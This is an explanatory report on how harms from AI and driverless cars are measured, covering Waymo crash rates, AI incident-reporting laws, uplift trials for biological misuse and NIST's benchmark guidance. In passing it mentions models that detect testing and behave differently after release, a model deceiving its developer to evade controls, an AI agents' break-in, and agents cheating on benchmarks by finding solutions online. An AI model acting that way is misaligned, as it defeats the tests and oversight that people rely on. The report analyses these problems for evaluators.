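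Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, though it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others can repeat the work. A similar result from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, is better evidence. The IIHS compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police, the Waymos had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Waymos' rate was 68% lower, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The institute has some connection to Waymo, which quotes its chief research officer among its "research partners".

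Its results also varied more from city to city. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the Waymos did slightly worse than people, on a small sample. The researchers had to read and classify the written account of each crash, and in *Rise of the machines* they called this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. If checking is this laborious for cars, it will be harder for products whose makers don't have to report every minor incident.

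### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that Waymos had also entered construction zones in May, and that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective action meant to solve the problem. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

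Waymo pointed out that its cars on Route 101 had hit nothing and injured no one (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The episode would therefore not appear in a count of injury crashes, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway. Both findings can be true, because the cars can injure far fewer people per mile on city streets and still handle a closed freeway lane badly. An average over 271 million miles gives almost no weight to the few miles that run past a road crew, and the crew may face more danger even while the public as a whole faces less.

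In July, after the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association had said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". A video of the Waymo at the police traffic break did circulate widely, but the department's stronger evidence was that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's attempted repair. The department acted on a near miss, before anyone was hurt, as aviation regulators often do. Supporters of evidence-based rules and supporters of weak precaution could both defend that decision.

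Near misses matter more as the harm gets rarer, and a short calculation shows why. If an event happens at an average rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

*e*^(−*rn*)

If an event occurs at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without the event, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, that limit is about 1.1 per 100 million miles. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over Waymo's entire distance would barely show that its cars were less deadly than average. The calculation also assumes that *r* stays constant, but a software update can change it suddenly.

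### Incident databases and reporting laws

Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. The main public records of what goes wrong are collections such as the AI Incident Database, whose editors work largely from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The count can't show whether AI had become more harmful, more people were using it, or journalists had become more interested.

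Counts of reported cases can be badly misleading. Suppose newspapers report 40 cases of dangerous medical advice from one chatbot and 10 from another. If people had 2 billion medical conversations with the first and 100 million with the second, the rates are 20 and 100 per billion conversations. The second chatbot is then five times as dangerous per conversation, assuming reporters find the same share of cases for both. They probably don't, since a famous product attracts more attention. A database of reported cases is still useful, because even a single well-documented case can show that a kind of failure exists and how it came about.

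Reporting laws are meant to make the record of AI incidents more complete by defining what counts as an incident and requiring companies to report it. The deadlines for reporting differ considerably among the main laws.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally due from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay its main high-risk rules |
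| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers a year later |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

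The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from the catastrophic risks the law names. It also covers one type of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Yet state officials judged that even the AI agents' break-in of summer 2026 fell below the reporting threshold. An official tally under SB 53 could therefore stay at zero through a year that worried nearly everyone in the field.

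Even a perfect set of incident reports gives only the number of incidents. To calculate a rate, a regulator also needs to know how much people used the system and for what, and companies rarely publish this information in a form that can be matched to the incidents.

### Watching systems after release

Monitoring could supply the missing exposure figures, because whoever runs a system can log its ordinary uses along with its failures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 review from NIST's AI center, which tests advanced models, starts by noting that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out how people will use a system. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently after release.

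The report sorts monitoring into six kinds. A hospital that uses an AI system to summarise patient records would want to know whether the summaries stay accurate when the record format changes (functionality), whether the service keeps running (operations), and whether doctors can understand the output well enough to catch its mistakes (human factors). It would also want to monitor for attacks and misuse (security), check that the system follows privacy law and other rules (compliance), and find out whether patients and staff are better off overall (large-scale impacts). The hospital's computer department probably already has good tools for monitoring operations, but it is much less likely to have any for large-scale impacts.

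Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that organisations share too little information about incidents, and repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. They had not settled who should do the monitoring or how often. The report collects practitioners' views and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, but it does show that specialists still lacked agreed methods and even common terms.

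A hospital that finds errors in 2% of its AI summaries has a defined event, a count and a measure of exposure. It still doesn't know whether tired doctors writing their own summaries would have made errors in 1% or 5%. Finding out requires a comparison, and an experiment is the cleanest way to get one.

### Marginal risk and uplift studies

With misuse, the comparison is the whole question, because a regulator needs to know the marginal risk, the part that the AI system adds. If a fraction *p*₀ of would-be attackers would succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and *p*₁ would succeed with an AI model as well, the marginal risk per attempt is

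*p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose 6% of people attempting a crime would succeed without an AI model and 9% would succeed with it. The model then adds three percentage points, and a regulator who blamed it for all 9% would overstate its effect threefold. Police records can't supply *p*₀, the success rate without the model, because they don't show whether a crime committed with the model's help would have succeeded without it. An uplift study estimates *p*₀ by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

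In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial to test whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory work relevant to making viruses. They recruited 153 people with little experience to stand in for an unskilled attacker, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, patience and other traits, so a large difference in results probably comes from the models. The internet-only group was the control, and its tools defined what counted as "already possible".

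The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks in a real laboratory. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference between the groups (the effect size) was −1.4 percentage points, which chance alone would easily produce. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most striking difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

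The trial is too small to show that the models gave no help. A rough 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about nine percentage points worse with LLMs to six points better, so the trial can't rule out a near doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect on beginners from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about experts or about the much stronger models on sale by the end of 2026.

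Estimates of harm can also depend on which outcome a trial measures. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. But a model that helps people write better plans may do little to help them carry the plans out, which is harder. A regulator who saw only this trial would judge the danger very differently from one who saw only the other.

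### Why uplift is hard to measure

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running randomised controlled trials (RCTs) like the one above. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and six dealt with biology. The researchers described nine problems, some familiar from medical trials and some specific to AI.

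Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial, because the company may update it without telling anyone. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had started to refuse more requests. If that happens in the middle of a three-month trial, the early and late participants have in effect used different products. The proposed remedy is for companies to guarantee researchers a frozen version of the model, which requires the companies' cooperation.

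It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. A patient in a drug trial who doesn't get the experimental drug usually has no way to obtain it, whereas a participant told to use only the internet can open a chatbot in another tab. This cheating makes the two groups more alike, which tends to hide any uplift. Some researchers issue locked-down laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that they can drop the data of participants who admit to cheating. Participants also know whether they have an AI system, and may try harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it.

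Researchers can't recruit terrorists for trials, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and patience differ. Participants' skill with AI also varies. One interviewee from an AI company thought a complete novice might gain almost nothing from a model at first, but a good deal after six months of practice. A short trial could therefore miss the help that a determined attacker would eventually get. Longer and more realistic trials would capture more of it, but they give participants more time to cheat, share tips or receive an updated model.

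A safety study can also test only a few of the many routes to a harmful goal. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others, though a busy official may read the result that way. Outsiders often can't tell what a company did in its own trial, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be made public. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of a bioweapons study could itself be dangerous.

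The most serious difficulty for lawmakers is that the baseline moves with each new model. Suppose beginners succeed at some dangerous task 5% of the time with a search engine, and three successive models raise this to 8%, 11% and 14%. If each study gives its control group the previous model, on the grounds that everyone already has it, each will find an uplift of three points and none will report the total of nine. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A law that excuses whatever people could get elsewhere, as SB 1047 did, would need to specify a date or a set of tools for the comparison, because otherwise each release helps to excuse the next. The moving baseline has some justification, since withholding the third model would prevent only the last three points. But a government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know about all nine.

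NIST is developing official guidance. The first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), appeared on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Shared conventions for control groups would be especially valuable, since two good studies of the same model can now report different uplift because one control group had better tools. Conventions would help less with the shortage of participants who resemble real attackers.

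### Harms that are hard to count

Experiments suit tasks that people can finish in days or weeks. Many of AI's likely harms develop more slowly, fall on people who never report them, or are spread so thinly that no single case looks like an incident. Measuring these harms usually requires a proxy, something countable that should rise and fall with the harm.

Loss of skill is a slow harm, but people's performance without AI is a fairly good proxy for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The drop fits the idea that doctors who rely on the software get worse without it, but the study was not randomised,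 and the patients or the workload may also have changed. Hospitals would not have filed incident reports about these examinations, because a missed growth leaves nothing to report until much later, if ever.

The method behind the 32% correction in the Waymo analysis could help measure harms that victims keep to themselves, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. Federal analysts used insurance data and a national telephone survey to estimate how many crashes were missing from police files. A government could likewise ask a random sample of people whether a scammer had used a cloned voice on them, and compare the answers with police complaints. Surveys would still miss victims who never learn that the voice was fake or that the image exists.

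People often can't tell that they have been discriminated against. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, and the bias is revealed only by the pattern across thousands of applicants. Investigators can test for it by sending a hiring system pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. This isolates the cause very well, but it doesn't show how many real applicants missed out on jobs because of the bias.

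Effects on employment are even more diffuse, and the monitoring report from NIST's AI center excluded broad economic trends from its scope. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. However, exposure is an estimate of which tasks AI could do, and young programmers might have struggled anyway after a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates.

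Some of the best proxies for AI harm are in companies' own logs. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to over a million people. The estimate has a defined event, a count and a measure of exposure, and most AI harm statistics lack at least one of these. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for similar people who don't use one, so the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more likely, less likely or neither.

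## How NIST builds a benchmark

OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a sign of suicidal planning. A rival that used a different definition would report a different rate, and nobody could compare the two rates without a shared method. NIST, a Commerce Department agency founded in 1901, is responsible for shared methods of measurement in the United States.

NIST sells jars of peanut butter from a batch whose fat, protein and vitamin content its chemists have carefully measured. A food laboratory can buy a jar, run its own tests and compare the results. If they differ, the laboratory knows that its method is inaccurate. This check is possible because the right answers were worked out in advance. NIST has managed something similar for face recognition software, but it is finding general-purpose AI models much harder.

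### A measurement agency without enforcement powers

NIST can't fine a food company over a false label, and it can't order an AI developer to run a test or hold back a model. Congress told it to research, measure and advise, so its AI guidance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that can't punish it, but it can also ignore guidance it dislikes.

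As the AI Safety Institute, NIST's AI center published what NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) called "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), criticized "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security. The center became industry's main government contact for testing AI systems. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

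The center got its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new term therefore presumably applies even to a program that compares two passport photos.

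The tasks of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) have hardly changed since 2025. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating American and foreign systems, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Its national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, which seems consistent with the evidence-based position. But the center must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore has a side in the policy dispute that its measurements are supposed to inform, which is a reason to want its methods made public.

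NIST produces both tests and guidance, which are easy to confuse. In 2026 the center tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and each report describes one model at one point in time. NIST's guidance tells others how to test. A company that says it followed the guidance chose, ran and graded its own test, and NIST may never have seen the result.

### How a draft becomes guidance

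NIST usually develops guidance by asking for information or gathering experts, publishing a draft, collecting public comments, and then issuing another draft or a final text. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) is about halfway through this process.

According to NIST, the center met foreign government testers and people from industry in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice in automated testing. It published the draft on 30 January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center asked readers what was missing, which practices were established and which were only emerging, and when another kind of test would work better. Anyone could email comments in any form until 31 March. The center said it did not plan to publish them, though it might have to disclose them on request. Outsiders will therefore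 struggle to tell which objections NIST considered and why it rejected some, unless commenters publish their letters, as several did.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The center's list of announcements on 6 December 2026 included no finished version, but it also omitted the January draft, so the absence isn't conclusive. NIST's newest AI documents also belong to a new series, SP 2400, so a final version might appear under a different number. A long wait would not be unusual, since the center's guidance on the misuse of AI models, AI 800-1, first appeared as a draft in July 2024 and went out for comment a second time in January 2025.

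People can use a draft before it is final. In July 2026, an international network of government AI testers referred readers of its guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) to AI 800-2 for advice on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But a lawmaker who wrote the January text into a statute would be relying on wording that NIST may still change.

### The choices in AI 800-2

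AI 800-2 is about benchmarks that a computer can run and score. The center considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they can't answer every question. The draft's advice covers three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and reporting the result. Suppose an energy regulator has the fifty replica grid networks described at the start of this report, and wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal black out a region.

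The regulator must first set an objective, because the same benchmark can serve different ones. A power company that wants a model to look for weak points in its own network cares about how well the model usually performs, while the regulator cares about the most it could do for a determined attacker. NIST notes in its draft that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", a line that Princeton University researchers quote in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

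The regulator must then choose a benchmark. The fifty replicas are a proxy for real grids, and a more realistic proxy takes more resources to build. An old, public benchmark lets the regulator compare the new model with earlier ones, but its solutions may be online and could have been in the model's training data. A new, secret benchmark avoids this problem but has no earlier results for comparison.

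For the second stage, the Princeton researchers list four principles from the draft: comparability, external validity (whether a result holds outside the test), cost control and getting the best performance from the model. These principles can conflict. Giving every model identical instructions, tools and time looks fair, but the instructions may suit one model better than another. Tuning the set-up for each model brings the test closer to what a patient criminal would do, but it costs more, and nobody can be sure that two models have been tuned equally well. A buyer comparing products would probably prefer identical conditions, while the regulator should favor tuning.

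The number of attempts matters more than one might expect. Suppose model A breaks into the same 35 replicas every time and always fails on the other 15, while model B has a 70% chance on each of the fifty at every attempt. In a single run both score about 35. Over five runs, A still has 35. B's chance of failing on a given replica five times in a row is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

so it will probably have entered all fifty. An attacker who can try again would rather have B, and a company that wants dependable help would rather have A.

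AI 800-2 treats the number of attempts as a setting that trades cost against certainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. They also checked how models handled reworded instructions and whether they could predict when they were likely to fail. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, which is an obstacle for the organisations the guidance is meant to help.

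The evaluator also has to debug the test. If a replica network crashes, it can look as if the model failed to break in. Answer keys can also be wrong. In a well-known customer service benchmark, the Princeton researchers found grading errors that made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. An agent may also cheat, for example by finding the solution on the internet. The score alone won't reveal this, so someone has to read a sample of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.

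In the last stage, the evaluator estimates the uncertainty and decides what to publish. A companion document, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in more detail. The draft suggests considering results for each test item as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item results and transcripts would both let outsiders find mistakes. But publishing the details of fifty successful break-ins could help criminals and would spoil the benchmark for later models, so the regulator might show the full record only to a few trusted reviewers.

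The draft also asks for qualified claims. A qualified claim would be "The model entered 31 of 50 replica networks within eight hours, using these tools" rather than "The model can hack the power grid." According to NIST, the center has complained elsewhere that people generalize AI test results beyond the test setting.

Two competent evaluators could follow all of this advice and still report different scores for the same model because they made different reasonable choices. The guidance should make those choices visible, but the scores still wouldn't be interchangeable. If a law depended on a score, someone would have to set those choices for all evaluators.

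### Face recognition, where NIST makes the choices itself

NIST has made those choices for face recognition. NIST says its AI testing began with automatic fingerprint matching in the late 1960s. It has compared commercial face recognition products since 2000, and its current series of tests has run continuously since 2017.

A developer sends NIST its algorithm as finished software that fits a common interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs from government files such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. The developers never see these images, so they can't train on them. NIST also limits how often a developer can submit, which makes it harder to find a version that scores well by trial and error. It publishes the results under the developer's name.

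In the simplest test, the software compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares a match. It can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a *false positive*, or false match, is a match between two different people. For a threshold *t*, the rates are

false negative rate = same-person pairs scoring below *t* / all same-person pairs

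false match rate = different-person pairs scoring *t* or more / all different-person pairs

Raising the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, as in this example with invented figures.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| High | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

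The right setting depends on the use. On a phone, a false negative means the owner has to type in a passcode, while a false match may let a thief read the owner's messages. In a police search, a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. NIST can compare algorithms without deciding which error is worse, by fixing the false match rate at some low level and measuring how often each algorithm then fails to recognise the right person.

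Measuring an error as rare as one in a million takes many comparisons, but a fairly small set of photos provides them. A set of *n* photos of different people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 photos give about 50 million. An algorithm with a false match rate of one in a million would make about 50 mistakes on them, enough for a decent estimate. The driverless cars, by contrast, had to cover hundreds of millions of miles before their analysts could say much about deaths.

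### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST had enough photos to test whether errors were more common in some demographic groups than others. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published the results in December 2019 as *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (NISTIR 8280). They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, and broke down the errors by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

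When comparing pairs of photos, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False match rates were highest for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men, often two to five times as many, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. False negatives varied much less between groups, often by a factor of less than three.

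Suppose an airport sets its threshold so that one in 100,000 impostors gets through on someone else's passport in the group with the lowest rate of false matches. If another group's rate is 100 times as high, one in 1,000 of its impostors gets through at the same threshold. The ratio doesn't determine how much harm follows, since 100 times a tiny rate can still be tiny. But an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between the groups.

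The study did not investigate causes, but some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the photos used in training matter. The gaps also varied greatly across algorithms, and a few of the more accurate ones showed no measurable gap in false matches when searching a large database. A police force or an airport could therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different product.

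The study relied on voluntary submissions, and Amazon, which was then selling face recognition to police, had not submitted its software. A submitted algorithm may also differ from the version a customer buys. The researchers measured what the software did with a photo, but a wrongful arrest also depends on whether a detective treats the match as a lead or as proof.

Because the task stays the same, NIST can track progress over time. In searches of a large mugshot collection, the best algorithm failed to find the right person about 4% of the time in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. In 2025 NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's search test with 12 million people, though the measure may not be strictly comparable. NIST now also publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth as it tests new algorithms. In 2022 Grother proposed ways to condense the differences between groups into a single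 figure, such as dividing the worst group's false match rate by an average across groups. Buyers can use such a figure to compare products on fairness as well as accuracy.

### Why faces are easier than chatbots

Face recognition suits measurement for much the same reasons peanut butter does. The task is clear, since two photos show either the same person or different people. NIST nearly always knows the answer because the government recorded who was in each picture, although clerical mistakes and identical twins cause some trouble. And a false match at a border gate does the same harm now as it did in 2019, so the test doesn't go out of date when the software improves.

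A general-purpose model has none of these advantages in full. People use the same model to write letters, check contracts and plan chemistry experiments, and many of these tasks have no single right answer. In a 2021 draft plan, NIST wrote that it did not believe one meaningful test could cover all of AI, and that it could not examine every use itself. NIST's 2026 projects reuse different parts of the face recognition method.

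The AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE), which NIST launched in July, also uses hidden test data. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST would grade models on data that only it holds. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. It starts with vision language models, which process both images and text, PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

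Hiding the test data makes it harder for developers to raise a model's score without improving the model. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a NIST draft that warns of this problem by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Secrecy is harder to keep for a large commercial model than for a face recognition algorithm. A commercial model often runs only on its developer's servers, so a tester has to send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them. Secrecy also doesn't help testers decide what to ask. A high score on hidden genomics problems shows skill at those problems, but a hospital would still have to work out whether they resemble the problems it faces.

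NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, describes a four-stage method by which an organisation builds an assessment for its own purposes. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts the AI system through a set of "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on the qualities it cares about. A hospital with an AI system that summarises patient records might have doctors work through old cases with and without the summaries, then record their mistakes and the time they took. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

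The hospital would learn far more about its summaries from such a test than from a general benchmark. But a second hospital would learn much less from it, and a regulator couldn't rank two systems that had been given different tests. An organisation that designs its own assessment can also make it too easy, deliberately or not. TEVV-Athlon is therefore better suited to deciding whether to buy or keep a system than to producing a number for use in a law.

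### DualChem and the missing answer key

The chemistry benchmark DualChem comes closer to the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from a partnership it began with the center in February 2025. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the government chose the subject of chemistry. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends. For example, a chemist might follow nearly the same procedure to make a medicine or a poison.

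DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and their purpose is ambiguous, whereas older benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

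Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

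The accuracy figures resemble a face recognition score because a chemistry question can have a right answer, just as the identity of the person in a passport photo is a fact. Grading refusals requires experts to judge whether the model *should* answer, given the risks and benefits. That judgment is an opinion about what might happen, so two equally qualified panels could grade the same refusal differently.

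Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a beginner could get from a model. Accuracy alone can't show this, so measuring it would take an uplift study of the kind the center's November draft covers. Until someone runs one, DualChem is better evidence of what models know and how poorly they weigh risk than of how many more people could make a chemical weapon.

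### The civil rights objection

In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and public interest groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) praised AI 800-2's effort to make tests more rigorous, but objected that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. An evaluator can follow good procedure and still miss the harm that matters most if nobody made detecting it an objective before testing began.

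NFHA had tried out the draft on several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial steering, in which an agent directs people toward different neighbourhoods according to their race. It used another AI model to score the answers, and found that the whole test could break if the provider withdrew that model. Staff who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

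The groups asked NIST to make testing for discrimination an explicit objective when evaluating systems used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and health care. Evaluators would check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, and whether its results put one group at a disadvantage. They would report performance separately for each group and keep monitoring the system after release. The coalition also wanted NIST to pay for new benchmarks in these fields and to advise evaluators on how to respond if they find harm.

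NIST's face recognition study is probably the best argument for the coalition. Grother and his colleagues found the gaps because they chose to look for them and had the data to sort errors by group. An evaluator can test for unequal treatment with matched pairs of buyers, as investigators do with job applications, even though nobody can say which house a model should recommend. Unequal results are harder to judge, because people may differ in income, location or what they asked for, and someone has to decide which differences a fair system should consider.

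Some of the coalition's requests are open to reasonable objections. It repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, which a voluntary document can't do. AI 800-2 also describes a general method, and a long list of harms might make it less useful to someone testing a model's arithmetic. But this is a weak reason to leave out a recommendation limited to high-stakes uses, where a few extra comparisons would be a small burden compared with the harm they might reveal.

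NIST does not appear to have answered the coalition publicly, though a final AI 800-2 could still adopt some of the coalition's proposals. The AI center seems less likely to produce the new benchmarks, because its mission lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples of risks to test for and doesn't mention discrimination. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which produced the face recognition study, would be a more natural place to develop a test of housing recommendations.

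## Checking what a test result shows

Suppose the energy regulator runs its test, and the new AI model breaks into 35 of the 50 replica grid networks. Before acting on that score, the regulator should find out how well breaking into replicas predicts the ability to black out a region, how far off the score could be, and whether the model behaves erratically in ways the average doesn't show. It should also check that the model got the score in the way the testers intended.

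### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. A written driving exam has good construct validity for knowledge of the road rules but much less for driving skill. Many AI benchmarks target qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Researchers pick tasks that seem to require the quality and treat the scores as a proxy for it.

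Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks justify their proxies. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

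| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar qualities | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

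Of the definitions the papers gave, 47.8% were for contested qualities such as "harmlessness", so even two benchmarks that define what they test could test different things under the same name. The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. In a mathematics exam without calculators, the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

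The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only what the papers reported, so a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never showed it. But a regulator can't assume a benchmark is valid without evidence, and the makers of nearly half of these benchmarks offered none.

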